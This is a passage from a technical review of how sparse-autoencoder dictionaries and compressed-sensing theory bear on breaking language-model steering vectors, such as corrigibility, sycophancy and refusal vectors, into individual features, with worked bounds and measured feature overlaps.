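For unit directions, δ₁ = 0. If two directions have cosine r, equal coefficients multiply the squared length by 1 + r, opposite ones multiply it by 1 − r, and every other combination falls in between. The pair with the largest |r| determines δ₂, so δ₂ equals the mutual coherence μ. For larger sets, Gershgorin's theorem gives δₖ ≤ (k − 1)μ. Uniqueness is ensured if (2k − 1)μ < 1, which is equivalent to the bound k < ½(1 + 1/μ), so restricted isometry adds nothing to mutual coherence unless a tighter bound on δ₂ₖ is known. Recovery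 is guaranteed if (2k − 1)μ < 0.707. A dictionary of 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions that reached the Welch bound would meet this condition up to k = 18.

Candes and Tao note that the constants never decrease as k grows, because larger sets include the smaller ones. Therefore δ₂ₖ ≥ μ for every k. If even one pair of features has an absolute cosine above 0.71, Cai and Zhang's guarantee does not hold for any description in that dictionary, even one that uses neither feature. Mayne and colleagues found such a pair, with a cosine of −0.82, in a Gemma Scope dictionary.

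This is partly an artefact of asking for one guarantee that covers every description. Deleting one feature of the pair leaves a dictionary whose constants may be much smaller. A guarantee for that dictionary applies only to comparisons between descriptions without the deleted feature. That restriction is acceptable if the two features are nearly opposite, but with many such pairs, the deletions would change the dictionary considerably.

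A random dictionary can allow many more simultaneous features than the worst-case bound guarantees. Rao (2023), in *Satisfying the Restricted Isometry Property with the Optimal Number of Rows*, summarises the known result that, for k active features out of m, k log(m/k) dimensions are enough for a random dictionary and necessary for any dictionary, up to a constant factor. In n dimensions, k can therefore be of order n/log(m/n), which is nearly proportional to n, whereas mutual coherence can never guarantee more than about √n/2 features in a large dictionary.

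However, the constant factor can make the condition very restrictive. For twice as many random directions as dimensions, Candes and Tao's original condition holds for k up to 0.00023m, which allows only one feature with 4,608 directions in 2,304 dimensions. In their experiments with the same ratio, basis pursuit kept succeeding until k was about 17 per cent of m, which would be roughly 780 features in this example. They call their numerical bounds overly pessimistic, and later conditions such as Cai and Zhang's are less restrictive.

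A trained dictionary may not behave like a random one, and checking it directly is hard. Tillmann and Pfetsch prove that computing δₖ and computing the spark are both NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute either for every dictionary in polynomial time. Bandeira and Dobriban (2012), in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard*, show that deciding whether a dictionary has the restricted isometry property for a given k and δ is also NP-hard. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017) extends the result to tests that only need to be right within a constant factor.

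These theorems are about the hardest cases, so a particular dictionary might still have a short proof, such as a very low μ. Failure is often much easier to prove, because one badly overlapping set of features is enough to show it.

### A thousand small coefficients

Suppose a dense intervention raises 1,000 features by the same amount a, and we apply the error bound with k = 20. The other 980 coefficients add up to T = 980a, so T/√k = 980a/√20 ≈ 219a. Since B is at least 2, the bound allows an error of 438a or more. The entire coefficient vector has length a√1,000 ≈ 31.6a, so an estimate that no feature changed would have an error of only 31.6a, and the bound would not rule it out.

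A larger k doesn't help, because even with B = 2 the bound drops below 31.6a only once k reaches 610, and the theorem then requires δ₁₂₂₀ < 0.707. In 2,304 dimensions, a typical set of 1,220 random directions already stretches some squared lengths almost threefold, so δ₁₂₂₀ is at least about 2.

The bound is tighter when the coefficients fall off quickly. Suppose there are again 1,000 features and no error in v, with k = 20 and B = 2. If the coefficients are a, a/2, a/3 and so on, the bound is still 1.4 times the length of c. If they are a, a/4, a/9 and so on, it is 2 per cent of that length. So the bound can be small even with many features, as long as those beyond the first few contribute very little in total.

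The dense description may still be correct, and in a dictionary with the largest possible spark, every other description would use more features. But Cai and Zhang's theorem no longer guarantees that basis pursuit will return anything close to it, even when v contains no error.

In *Compressed Sensing with Coherent and Redundant Dictionaries*, Candès, Eldar and colleagues (2010) recover signals from incomplete measurements even when the dictionary is highly overcomplete and its directions overlap strongly. This is possible because they need only the signal, and any coefficients that produce it will do. *ℓ¹-Analysis Minimization and Generalized (Co-)Sparsity* (2017) contrasts this with earlier work that tried to recover the coefficients and had to assume little overlap. The 2010 result does not remove the limits above, because an experimenter who steers a model already has the steering vector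 v, which corresponds to the signal, and only the coefficients are in doubt.

### When the list of features is given

Sometimes the features are fixed in advance and only their coefficients are missing. A researcher might take all features whose labels mention politeness and ask how much of each a steering vector contains. Let D_S be the matrix of the k chosen columns. If they are linearly independent, least squares finds the one combination that comes closest to v:

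c_S = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀv

No search through sets of features is needed, and k can be as large as n. An error in v can still change the coefficients, by an amount that depends on the *condition number* κ of D_S, which is the largest factor by which D_S changes the length of a coefficient vector divided by the smallest. If v lies in the span of the chosen features, an error of 1 per cent of v's length can change the coefficient vector by up to κ per cent of that vector's length.

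In high dimensions, κ for random directions approaches (1 + √γ)/(1 − √γ), where γ = k/n. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (Zhou, 2026) takes this limit from random matrix theory and applies it to steering.

| γ = k/n | k when n = 2,304 | Condition number κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 576 | 3 |
| 0.81 | 1,866 | 19 |

If the list is right, a few dozen features with random directions cause little loss of precision, and even several hundred are manageable. Overlap between related features can matter more than their number. Two features with a cosine of −0.82 have a condition number of 3.2, slightly worse than that of 576 random ones. Increasing both by one adds a vector of length 0.6, compared with 1.4 for two perpendicular features. A modest error in v can therefore look like a substantial increase in both.

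Least squares can't confirm that the list of features was right, because it returns coefficients for any independent set. The only sign of a bad list is a large unexplained remainder, which needs to be compared with the remainder for a random vector. In 2,304 dimensions, 576 independent directions explain on average a quarter of a random vector's squared length.

Errors also grow when we compare two lists of features. Two lists of 1,000 features with none in common involve 2,000 directions. For a typical random set of 2,000 directions in 2,304 dimensions, some coefficient vectors are about 15 times as long as the vectors they produce. Two such descriptions could therefore differ greatly even though their steering vectors nearly agree.

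### When no coefficient may be negative

Some interventions only raise features, and SAE encoders only produce non-negative coefficients. Ruling out negative coefficients can leave only one possible description, even when descriptions of any length are allowed, so a preference for short ones is unnecessary.

All non-negative combinations of the dictionary's directions form a cone with its tip at the origin. Suppose some hyperplane through the origin contains k linearly independent directions and has all the others strictly on one side. The k directions then span a *face* of the cone. Let h be a vector perpendicular to the hyperplane and pointing to the side with the other directions. Any v built from the k features has h·v = 0. If a description of v with non-negative coefficients also included another feature, h·v would be positive, which is a contradiction. The description can therefore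 use only the k features, and its coefficients are unique because the k directions are linearly independent.

Donoho and Tanner (2008), in *Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications*, show that this condition is also necessary, so a non-negative description is the only one exactly when its features span a face. If all directions lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, a slice across the cone is a polytope with at most one corner per feature. Every non-negative description with k features is unique if each direction gives a corner and the polytope is *k-neighborly*, meaning that every set of k corners spans a face. In three dimensions, only a tetrahedron has an edge between every pair of corners, but in four or more dimensions, polytopes with any number of corners can have this property.

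In *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System*, Wang, Xu and Tang (2010) give an equivalent condition on the null space: each of its non-zero vectors must have at least k + 1 positive and k + 1 negative entries. They also prove that n must be at least 2k + 1, so k can be at most 1,151 for any dictionary in 2,304 dimensions. They cite a sinusoid-based construction by Donoho and Tanner that reaches this limit.

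If the directions surround the origin, however, no vector has a unique non-negative description. Some non-negative weights w, not all zero, then satisfy Dw = 0, and adding any positive multiple of w to a non-negative description gives another one for the same vector. For example, raising each feature by its weight in w is the same as not steering at all. The triangle is one such case, with w = (1, 1, 1).

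Random directions in a large dictionary almost always surround the origin, meaning that no hyperplane through the origin has all of them on one side. Donoho and Tanner rely on a theorem by Wendel about directions drawn independently from a distribution that is symmetric about the origin. The probability that m such directions in n dimensions all lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin equals the probability of fewer than n heads in m − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This probability is ¾ for three directions in a plane and exactly ½ whenever m = 2n. For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, it is below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, because the coin would have to land heads fewer than 2,304 times when about 8,190 heads are expected.

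Donoho and Tanner extend the calculation to a description with k features. For a random dictionary of m directions in n dimensions, the probability that this is the only non-negative description falls quickly from almost 1 to almost 0 around k = 2n − m. The limit is about n/2 features when m = 1.5n, and the formula allows none when m is above 2n.

The symmetry assumption is essential, because directions that share a common component may all lie on one side of the origin, however many there are. Wang and colleagues prove that random dictionaries of zeros and ones, with an added row of ones, have unique non-negative descriptions for k proportional to n at any fixed ratio m/n. The first requirement, that all directions lie on one side of the origin, is easier to check for a trained dictionary than restricted isometry, because a linear programme can search for a vector h that has a positive inner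 product with every direction.

If such an h exists, the sign restriction can also protect against errors. Kueng and Jung (2016), in *Robust Nonnegative Sparse Recovery and the Nullspace Property of 0/1 Measurements*, combine it with a version of the null-space condition that allows for noise. Ordinary least squares with non-negative coefficients then recovers every non-negative description with at most k features, with an error no larger than a constant times the error in v. The method doesn't need a penalty on the coefficients or an estimate of the error. If no such h exists, the shortest non-negative description may still be unique, as in the triangle, but the preference for short descriptions is then also needed to single it out.

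### A claimed threshold for collapse

Zhou applies similar geometry to steering and claims that adding features works up to a critical number proportional to n, beyond which the combination collapses. The derivation assumes a dictionary of directions drawn at random from a sphere. A set of features counts as feasible if some non-zero, non-negative combination of them has no positive inner product with any inactive feature. Zhou's equation for the critical density γ* = k/n, leaving out a term that vanishes in high dimensions, is

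√γ* + √(2(m/n − γ*) log(1/Δ)) = 1, with 1/Δ ≈ e(m/n − γ*)/√(2π)

For m/n = 7, the second square root is 5.3 at γ* = 0 and still 4.7 at γ* = 1. The left-hand side is never below 5.3, so the equation has no solution. It also has no solution for Zhou's own SAE, where m/n = 8. A version in the paper's appendix has m/n − γ* in the denominator inside the logarithm, which at these ratios gives the square root of a negative number. Both versions have solutions only if m/n is below about 2.1.

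Wendel's theorem explains why no threshold appears. Zhou's feasibility criterion requires all the inactive directions to lie on the same side of a hyperplane through the origin. Random directions almost never do when m − k is well above 2n. By that criterion, steering would collapse even with a single feature.

Zhou nevertheless reports that experiments showed an abrupt transition and closely matched the theory. The experiments add features for colours, shapes and materials in Qwen-VL-Chat, a model that processes images and text. There were about 500 features to choose from in 4,096 dimensions, so k/n could not exceed 0.12. Zhou measured how much of the added vector the SAE attributed to other features, not how the model's output changed. The measurements may show that the SAE reads the vector less accurately as features accumulate, but they can't confirm the predicted threshold, because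 the equation for it has no solution for this dictionary.

The paper also says that the condition number becomes infinite at γ*, but the formula it uses becomes infinite only as k approaches n. Its data on overlap suggest a milder problem. Features of the same category, such as colours, had pairwise cosines of about 0.15. Twenty features that all overlapped this much would have a condition number of 2.1, compared with about 1.15 for twenty random directions in the same space.

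## Measurements: how much the features of trained dictionaries overlap

The guarantees from the theory of sparse descriptions depend on how much decoder directions overlap, which anyone can compute from a published SAE's decoder matrix. On average, features in trained dictionaries overlap only a little more than random directions. The largest overlaps, which determine the worst-case guarantees, are close to 1.

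### Decoder cosines

In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest feature activations at each token. They report the largest cosine between two decoder directions and the 90th percentile of their overlap measure.

| Model and layer | Features | Active per token | Largest cosine | 90th percentile |
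|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, layer 3 | 4,096 | 16 | 0.986 | 0.33 |
| Pythia 70M, layer 3 | 4,096 | 32 | 0.989 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 131,072 | 32 | 1.000 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 131,072 | 64 | 1.000 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 131,072 | 128 | 1.000 | 0.44 |

The Pythia figures are averages over three training runs, which hardly differed. A cosine that rounds to 1.000 means the two directions are less than 2 degrees apart. Between 80 and 88 per cent of the features in the Llama dictionaries were dead, meaning they never became active. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the high maximum to near-copies among the features that the SAE does use. If they are right, an analyst could not remove the closest pair simply by deleting dead features. The nearly opposite pair that Mayne and colleagues found shows that the maximum in one Gemma Scope dictionary is at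 least 0.82.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of features in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. At layer 12, the averages they plot lie roughly between 0.02 and 0.04, depending on how many features are active per token. Random directions in the same 2,304-dimensional space would average about 0.017.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, took a different average over 40 released matrices, of which 24 were SAE decoders and 16 came from inside a language model. Suppose a linear readout for feature i returns exactly 1 when that feature alone is on at strength 1. It will also respond to other features, and the smallest possible sum of its squared responses to them is 1/hᵢ − 1, where

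hᵢ = dᵢᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹dᵢ

is the feature's *leverage*. The leverages of all features add up to n, so total interference is lowest when they are all equal. Random dictionaries came within 0.05 per cent of that minimum. The 40 trained matrices exceeded it by between 0.55 and 20 per cent, with the largest excess at layer 17 of Qwen3-8B. Width mattered little: for Pythia-160M, the excess was about 7 per cent whether the dictionary had 5 or 85 times as many features as dimensions.

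So even the worst of these dictionaries is not far from the lowest possible average. But this average can't detect duplicates. Borobia and colleagues point out that a dictionary made of several copies of one set of perpendicular directions reaches that minimum exactly, although nobody could tell the copies apart.

Near-duplicates are most common among the features that matter most in ordinary descriptions. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined more than 600 SAEs, including ones for Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, and counted two features as near-duplicates if their decoder cosine was above 0.7. They ranked features by their average share of a token's total activation. In the median SAE, features in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature.

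Features with more similar decoder directions also tended to have more similar written explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.42. This is evidence that features picked for a shared topic overlap more than features picked at random.

### The guarantees that survive

The largest cosine between two features is 0.986. At that value, the uniqueness bound from mutual coherence covers only descriptions with a single feature. The restricted isometry guarantee for basis pursuit does not apply to the whole dictionary, because it requires every cosine to be below 0.71.

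When two feature directions have a cosine of 0.9995, even single-feature descriptions are unreliable. Replacing one feature with the other changes the steering vector by only 3 per cent of its length. Raising one coefficient by ten and lowering the other by ten adds a vector of length 0.32, so a small error in the steering vector can look like two large, opposite changes. The sum of the two coefficients is still well determined, so a reader can trust a statement about the pair, such as "features i and j together rose by three", even when the division between them is arbitrary.

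Other guarantees don't depend on the worst pair. The spark could still be high, because near-duplicates need not be exact duplicates. Duplicates outside a fixed list of features also don't affect the least-squares coefficients for that list.

Nelson and colleagues cite a finding by Zhu and others that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions. An SAE whose activations cannot be negative needs two features to represent movement both ways along a line. If two directions were exactly opposite, their features could cancel, and no vector would have a unique non-negative description.

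Chaudhry and colleagues also trained SAEs with a penalty on squared activations and a sparsity penalty that varies between features. For Llama, with about 34 features active per token, the largest cosine between features fell from 1.000 to 0.585, but explained variance also fell, from 0.51 to 0.20, leaving most of the variance in the activations unexplained. With about 126 active features, the largest cosine under this method was 0.989, almost as high as in the TopK dictionaries.

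### Why trained features overlap

The rows of an SAE's encoder matrix are also directions, and they determine when each feature is active. The cosines between them can differ greatly from those between the decoder directions. Zhang and Wang found that, in the most dominant quarter of features, pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.7 had an average encoder similarity of 0.43. Only decoder cosines affect how many descriptions a steering vector has, because the sum Dc does not involve the encoder.

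Zhang and Wang explain why training discourages overlap in the encoder but not in the decoder. If two features had the same encoder row and threshold, they would always be active together at the same strength. A single feature with direction dᵢ + dⱼ could then replace them and give the same reconstruction with one fewer active feature, so the sparsity penalty discourages such pairs. The penalty does not discourage two features from having similar decoder directions if they are active on different tokens.

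Categories with subcategories produce this arrangement. Suppose a model represents text in base64, a way of encoding data as characters, by a direction p, and adds a perpendicular direction q₁ for digits in such text and another, q₂, for letters. With the dictionary features p, q₁ and q₂, a digit takes two active features. With (p + q₁)/√2 and (p + q₂)/√2 instead, it takes only one, and the sum of activations falls from 2 to 1.41. But these two features have a cosine of 0.5, because both contain p. If q₁ and q₂ were half as long as p, the cosine would be 0.8, so finer distinctions produce closer features.

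In *feature splitting*, narrower features replace a broad one. In *feature absorption*, the broad feature remains but stays inactive in some cases it should cover, because a narrower feature activates in its place. In the base64 example, if the broad feature p remained, it would have a cosine of 0.71 with the feature for digits.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives both effects from the training objective, assuming a penalty on the sum of activations and an encoder that finds the best code. The result concerns an optimal dictionary that contains a general feature 1 and a specific feature 2, with directions d₁ and d₂. Dividing each activation of feature 2 by the feature's average activation and subtracting 1 gives a value that is −1 wherever feature 2 is off. The quantity −cos(d₁, d₂) must lie between the smallest and largest of these values on the tokens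 where feature 1 is off. If feature 2 is active only when feature 1 is, the only such value is −1, so the cosine must be 1 and no optimal dictionary can contain the two as separate directions. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both p and q₁, and the objective favours split or absorbed features instead.

For mutually exclusive features, by contrast, the condition can allow any amount of overlap. Dorrell shows that a set of exclusive categories, such as kinds of animal, is stable at any angles if at least half of all tokens belong to none of the categories.

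Overlap can also come from a badly chosen sparsity level. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from five perpendicular features, of which two were active on average. Feature 0 tended to be active together with each of the others. An SAE allowed two active features per input recovered all five directions. An SAE allowed an average of 1.8 added a little of feature 0 to each of the other four directions. When feature 0 tended to be inactive while the others were active, the SAE subtracted some of it from them instead.

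Such mixing improves reconstruction when the SAE can't use enough features. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE limited to five had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct directions under the same limit had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the limit is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error. Too high a limit also leads to mixing, though many features in their artificial data stayed correct.

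Mixing creates overlap even when the underlying features have none. Given five perpendicular directions of equal length, adding 0.3 of the fifth to each of the others raises their cosines with the fifth from 0 to 0.29, and their cosines with one another from 0 to 0.08. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average decoder cosine rose sharply when fewer than about 200 features were active per token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many public SAEs use fewer than 100, so some of the overlap in these dictionaries may be avoidable. However, no dictionary of this size in 2,304 dimensions could have a mutual coherence low enough to guarantee that codes with 200 features are unique.

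Some of the overlap depends on what the model has learned. Borobia and colleagues compared SAEs for SmolLM2-135M with SAEs that EleutherAI had trained by the same recipe on a randomly initialised copy of the model. At all ten layers, interference was closer to the minimum in the SAEs for the random copy, exceeding it by at most 0.65 per cent. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it fits the other explanations, since activations without learned categories or correlations give an SAE little to split or mix.

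### Features that are rarely active together

Mutual coherence covers every pair of features in the dictionary, including pairs that are never active on the same token. Nelson and colleagues therefore define an approximate restricted isometry condition that applies only to sets of features active on at least one of two independently chosen tokens in the data.

To estimate how well a dictionary meets the condition, they take the 2k features that respond most strongly to one token, where k is the number of features the SAE keeps per token. They in effect sum each feature's squared cosines with the others, then average the sums. For a TopK SAE with 4,096 features and k = 40, which they trained on layer 12 of Pythia-160M (n = 768), the average was 0.183, compared with about 0.103 for 80 random directions. This corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.048 instead of 0.036, so on average these features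 overlap only slightly more than random directions. A few pairs could still overlap much more, since four pairs with a cosine of 0.98 among the 80 features would more than account for the difference.

A dictionary's features can overlap heavily overall even when the ones used on each input are well separated. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built an SAE whose encoder uses *matching pursuit*, a simpler version of orthogonal matching pursuit that doesn't refit earlier coefficients. After each step, the unexplained remainder is perpendicular to the feature just chosen. If another feature has a cosine of 0.98 with the chosen one, only its perpendicular component, about a fifth of its length, can match the remainder, so the encoder will rarely choose both.

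In vision models, Costa and colleagues used the Babel function to measure cumulative overlap, both across the whole dictionary and among the features active together. Matching-pursuit SAEs had more overlap than standard ones across the whole dictionary, but less among features active together. Standard SAEs, which most steering experiments use, often activated features that interfered with one another. Co-activation patterns therefore don't reliably prevent interference in standard SAEs, at least in vision models.

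Zhang and Wang's data on language models also suggest partial protection. Among feature pairs with similar decoder directions, 21.5 per cent were active at largely separate positions. In another 15.3 per cent, one feature was active mostly where the other was, which absorption might produce. Most pairs fitted neither pattern.

Two near-duplicate features can't be distinguished by their directions alone, even if they are active in different places in the text. If one is active on one token and the other on a second token, Nelson and colleagues' condition covers both. They assume that this can happen for any two features, so their constant is at least the mutual coherence of the dictionary. On ordinary text, the right feature can be identified from the rest of the activation, which the encoder also uses.

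Zhang and Wang give an example from an SAE with about 65,000 features on Pythia-160M. One feature is active on "the" in definite-article contexts, and another on possessives such as "whose". The cosine between their decoder directions is 0.74, and between their encoder directions 0.21. In the sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Zhang and Wang then added equally long vectors along each decoder direction in 18 prompts where neither feature was active. Although the features' labels describe different grammatical contexts, steering with either had almost the same effect. Both raised the score of the token "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and the overall effects on the model's output had a cosine of 0.94.

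An experimenter who builds a dense intervention can combine features that are not active together on ordinary text. Zhang and Wang added the two directions separately, and none of these studies tested such combinations, so the rest of this paragraph is an inference. On ordinary text, the context helps to show which of several similar features is active and limits how many are active at once. A steering vector has no context of its own, and the experimenter can include as many similar features as the dictionary contains. A feature-by-feature description of the vector should therefore be less reliable than an SAE code with the same number of features from the same dictionary.

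Suppose twenty features all have a cosine of 0.74 with one another, and an experimenter raises each by one. The sum has a length of 17.4, nearly four times the 4.5 that the same coefficients would give with perpendicular features. Raising any one of the twenty by 15 would account for 75 per cent of the sum's squared length, so a list of twenty labels would describe what is mostly a single push.

The same reasoning applies when the dictionary mixes features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that steering with one mixed feature can activate combinations that the model never encountered in training, such as a token that is a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once. A mixed feature can also have negative components, and the opposite of a feature direction may not mean anything. They suspect that this partly explains disappointing steering results, but they didn't test it.

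Borobia and colleagues' worst-case results give a rough idea of how many features can be combined arbitrarily before at least one becomes unreadable. They consider all rules that decide whether a feature is on by comparing a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold. In each of the 40 trained matrices, at least one feature could not be read by any such rule once combinations could include enough features, between 13 and 45 depending on the matrix. Random dictionaries of the same shapes reached this point with 4 to 40 more features. These results cover all combinations, including those that never occur in text, so they have little bearing on ordinary SAE codes and are more relevant to an experimenter who combines features freely.

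### Different dictionaries from the same model

So far the dictionary has been fixed, but a feature-level description also depends on which dictionary a researcher uses. According to Zhang and Wang, Paulo and Belrose found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only about 30 per cent of their features.

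Zhang and Wang also summarise *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, in which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found evidence that SAE features are not unique, not complete and not indivisible. One of their methods was to train a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, which broke features down into further components. Dorrell's theory suggests that widening the dictionary won't resolve this, because the categories keep getting finer. In the limit of very wide dictionaries, the optimum assigns a separate feature to every direction in which the data points lie.

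Nelson and colleagues measured agreement between dictionaries separately from agreement between codes. They trained SAEs on Pythia-160M with different seeds, matched the features of each pair of dictionaries by cosine similarity, and compared which features were active on the same tokens. They divided the number of features active in both SAEs by the number active in either. The last column converts this ratio into an approximate number of shared features out of 40.

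| SAE | Average cosine of paired features | Agreement of active features | Shared out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 23 |
| TopK with negative activations allowed | 0.873 | 0.631 | 31 |
| The same, with a penalty on overlap among competing features | 0.858 | 0.526 | 28 |
| The same, with the penalty and a multi-step encoder | 0.797 | 0.375 | 22 |

With standard TopK SAEs, changing the random seed replaced nearly half of the features that describe a token, even though the paired directions were fairly similar. Allowing negative activations helped most, perhaps because the dictionary no longer needed pairs of opposite directions. The penalty on overlap reduced agreement between the SAEs' own codes, but increased it in the vision model DINOv2.

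The penalty did help when Nelson and colleagues found the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit instead of the SAE's encoder, raising agreement on Pythia from 0.398 to 0.472. This matters for steering because researchers can apply orthogonal matching pursuit directly to a steering vector. Even with the improvement, only about 26 of 40 features matched.

They also prove that two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionaries and codes if both reconstruct the data accurately, satisfy the approximate restricted isometry condition, and activate features in sufficiently varied combinations. The possible differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does, but real SAEs leave a substantial error. When they checked the proof in the software Lean, they found that one assumption about variety was too weak and strengthened it. Nelson and colleagues do not claim that the result extends beyond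 the training distribution. Dorrell found that real SAEs met his optimality conditions on their training data but increasingly failed them on less similar datasets, which is a reason for caution about extending the result.

The description of a steering intervention therefore depends on the dictionary, even when the intervention uses a single feature. Suppose the feature's counterpart in a second dictionary has a cosine of 0.813 with it, the average for TopK SAEs. The counterpart alone can account for only 66 per cent of the steering vector's squared length. The remaining 34 per cent must be attributed to other features or left out of the description. A researcher using the second dictionary would then report side effects on several features, although a researcher using the first would describe the same vector as a change to only one.

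## Experiments that break a finished steering vector into features

Even with a fixed dictionary, a researcher still has to find the coefficients that express a contrastive vector in terms of the dictionary's features. Mayne and colleagues tried using the SAE's own encoder, which already turns vectors into lists of features. For a corrigibility steering vector, the encoder returned almost the same top features as it did for a vector of zeros.

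### Why the encoder's list is wrong

The corrigibility dataset has 340 contrastive pairs, 290 for building the vector and 50 for testing it. Mayne and colleagues used layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, where the vector steered best, and a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features, of which 173 are active on an average token. They also built vectors for six other behaviours. The table shows three features that were among the five strongest in every vector.

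| Feature | Zero vector | Corrigibility | Sycophancy | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 89.06 | 95.04 | 90.90 | 101.77 |
| 15603 | 35.94 | 36.34 | 36.69 | 41.35 |
| 7589 | 19.80 | 18.89 | 19.32 | 14.12 |

For each feature, the encoder computes wᵢ·v + bᵢ, where v is the input vector, wᵢ is a row of the encoder's matrix and bᵢ is a bias. The encoder outputs 95 for feature 4888 in the corrigibility vector, but 89 of that is the bias, which it would output even for a zero vector. The biases dominate because steering vectors have small norms. All seven had smaller norms than the activations that Mayne and colleagues recorded on 200,000 tokens of ordinary text.

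Making the vector longer doesn't solve this. Some components of activations are present whatever the text is about. For feature 4888, these components make wᵢ·x strongly negative, and the SAE has learned a large positive bias that offsets this, so the sum is close to zero on average. Subtracting one activation from another removes the shared components, but the encoder still adds the bias. If the corrigibility vector were ten times as long, feature 4888's activation would be about 149, of which 89 would still come from the bias.

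The encoder also can't output negative numbers, although the difference between two activations should have a negative coefficient for any feature that is more active on the negative prompt. Of the features active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2 per cent were more active on the negative ones. Among the 100 features with the largest average differences, between 44 and 58 had negative differences, depending on the behaviour. About half is expected, since swapping the two sets of prompts reverses every sign. The encoder outputs zero for all of these features, or activates other features in their place.

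Feature 3517 is an example of such a replacement. It was rarely active on either kind of prompt, yet it appeared in the encoder's decomposition of the steering vector. Mayne and colleagues trace this to feature 14004, which was active on the negative prompts. The directions of the two features have a cosine of −0.82, so a vector that points away from feature 14004 points towards feature 3517.

They do not specify whether −0.82 is a cosine between decoder directions or between encoder rows. Elsewhere they use "feature directions" for the encoder rows, and the encoder row determines whether feature 3517 appears in the list. If −0.82 is an encoder cosine, it puts no lower limit on the dictionary's mutual coherence (μ), which depends only on decoder directions. The claims that this dictionary has μ of at least 0.82 and fails the restricted isometry condition would then need support from another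 pair of features. This would not affect the decoder cosines above 0.98 that Chaudhry and others measured in different SAEs.

If the −0.82 between features 3517 and 14004 is the cosine of their decoder vectors, raising feature 3517 is similar to lowering feature 14004 but not equivalent. The closest match to lowering feature 14004 by one is raising feature 3517 by 0.82, which accounts for only 67 per cent of the squared length of that change. A method that allowed negative coefficients could therefore usually tell the two apart.

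When features i and j point in exactly opposite directions, a vector that lowers one can also be read as raising the other. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the right reading may then depend on the activation to which the vector is added. Suppose an experimenter adds −2dᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i. If feature i is active at 3, the natural reading is that it falls to 1. If feature i is inactive, the same vector raises feature j to 2. They leave open whether the model behaves differently in the two cases. If it does, no single list of features describes the vector in every context.

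Breaking a steering vector into features can fail in two separate ways. The encoder gives wrong coefficients for inputs unlike its training data, which a better algorithm can correct. The dictionary may also allow several good lists of features for the same vector, because it has a null space and near-duplicate features. In that case, a better algorithm will only pick one of the lists more reliably.

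### Searching the dictionary without the encoder

One repair is to discard the encoder and look for a short combination of decoder directions that comes close to v. In Google DeepMind's 2024 progress update on interpretability, which also contains steering experiments by Conmy and Nanda, Lewis Smith describes an algorithm for this called *gradient pursuit*. The remainder is whatever part of v the current list doesn't explain, so it starts out equal to v. Each step then does the following:

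1. Find the feature whose direction has the largest inner product with the remainder, and add it to the list.
2. Adjust the coefficients of all listed features in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, using the best step size.
3. Set any negative coefficients to zero.

Gradient pursuit approximates orthogonal matching pursuit. It has no bias, so it returns an empty list for a zero vector. But step 3 still requires non-negative coefficients, so a feature like 3517 can still stand in for a negative amount of feature 14004. Dropping step 3 and comparing absolute inner products in step 1 would allow negative coefficients.

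Smith tested gradient pursuit on ordinary activations. With the same number of features, its reconstructions preserved the model's predictions better than the encoder's did. A random dictionary of the same size performed very poorly. A good description with few features is therefore some evidence that the dictionary suits the activations. The evidence for the individual entries is weaker, because gradient pursuit and the encoder agreed well on where one example feature was strongly active, but hardly at all on where it was weakly active.

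*Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, also uses only the decoder. It uses gradient descent to find coefficients that give a high cosine similarity with a concept vector while keeping the expected number of features low. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the method finds the relative sizes of the coefficients but not the strength of the intervention.

For some steering vectors, searches of this kind give consistent answers. In Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, gradient pursuit reduced a refusal direction to two features. Removing the two-feature version from the model's activations suppressed refusals better than removing the original direction did. Another search algorithm selected the same two features, which also had the largest entries in the difference between average SAE codes for harmful and harmless prompts. This agreement between three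 methods suggests that the result does not depend on the choice of algorithm, although the evaluation used only 100 prompts and a single safety classifier. For sycophancy, a three-feature version steered Phi-3 Mini less effectively than the original vector, and no sparse combination of features reproduced the effect in two Gemma models.

### Choosing features by their effect

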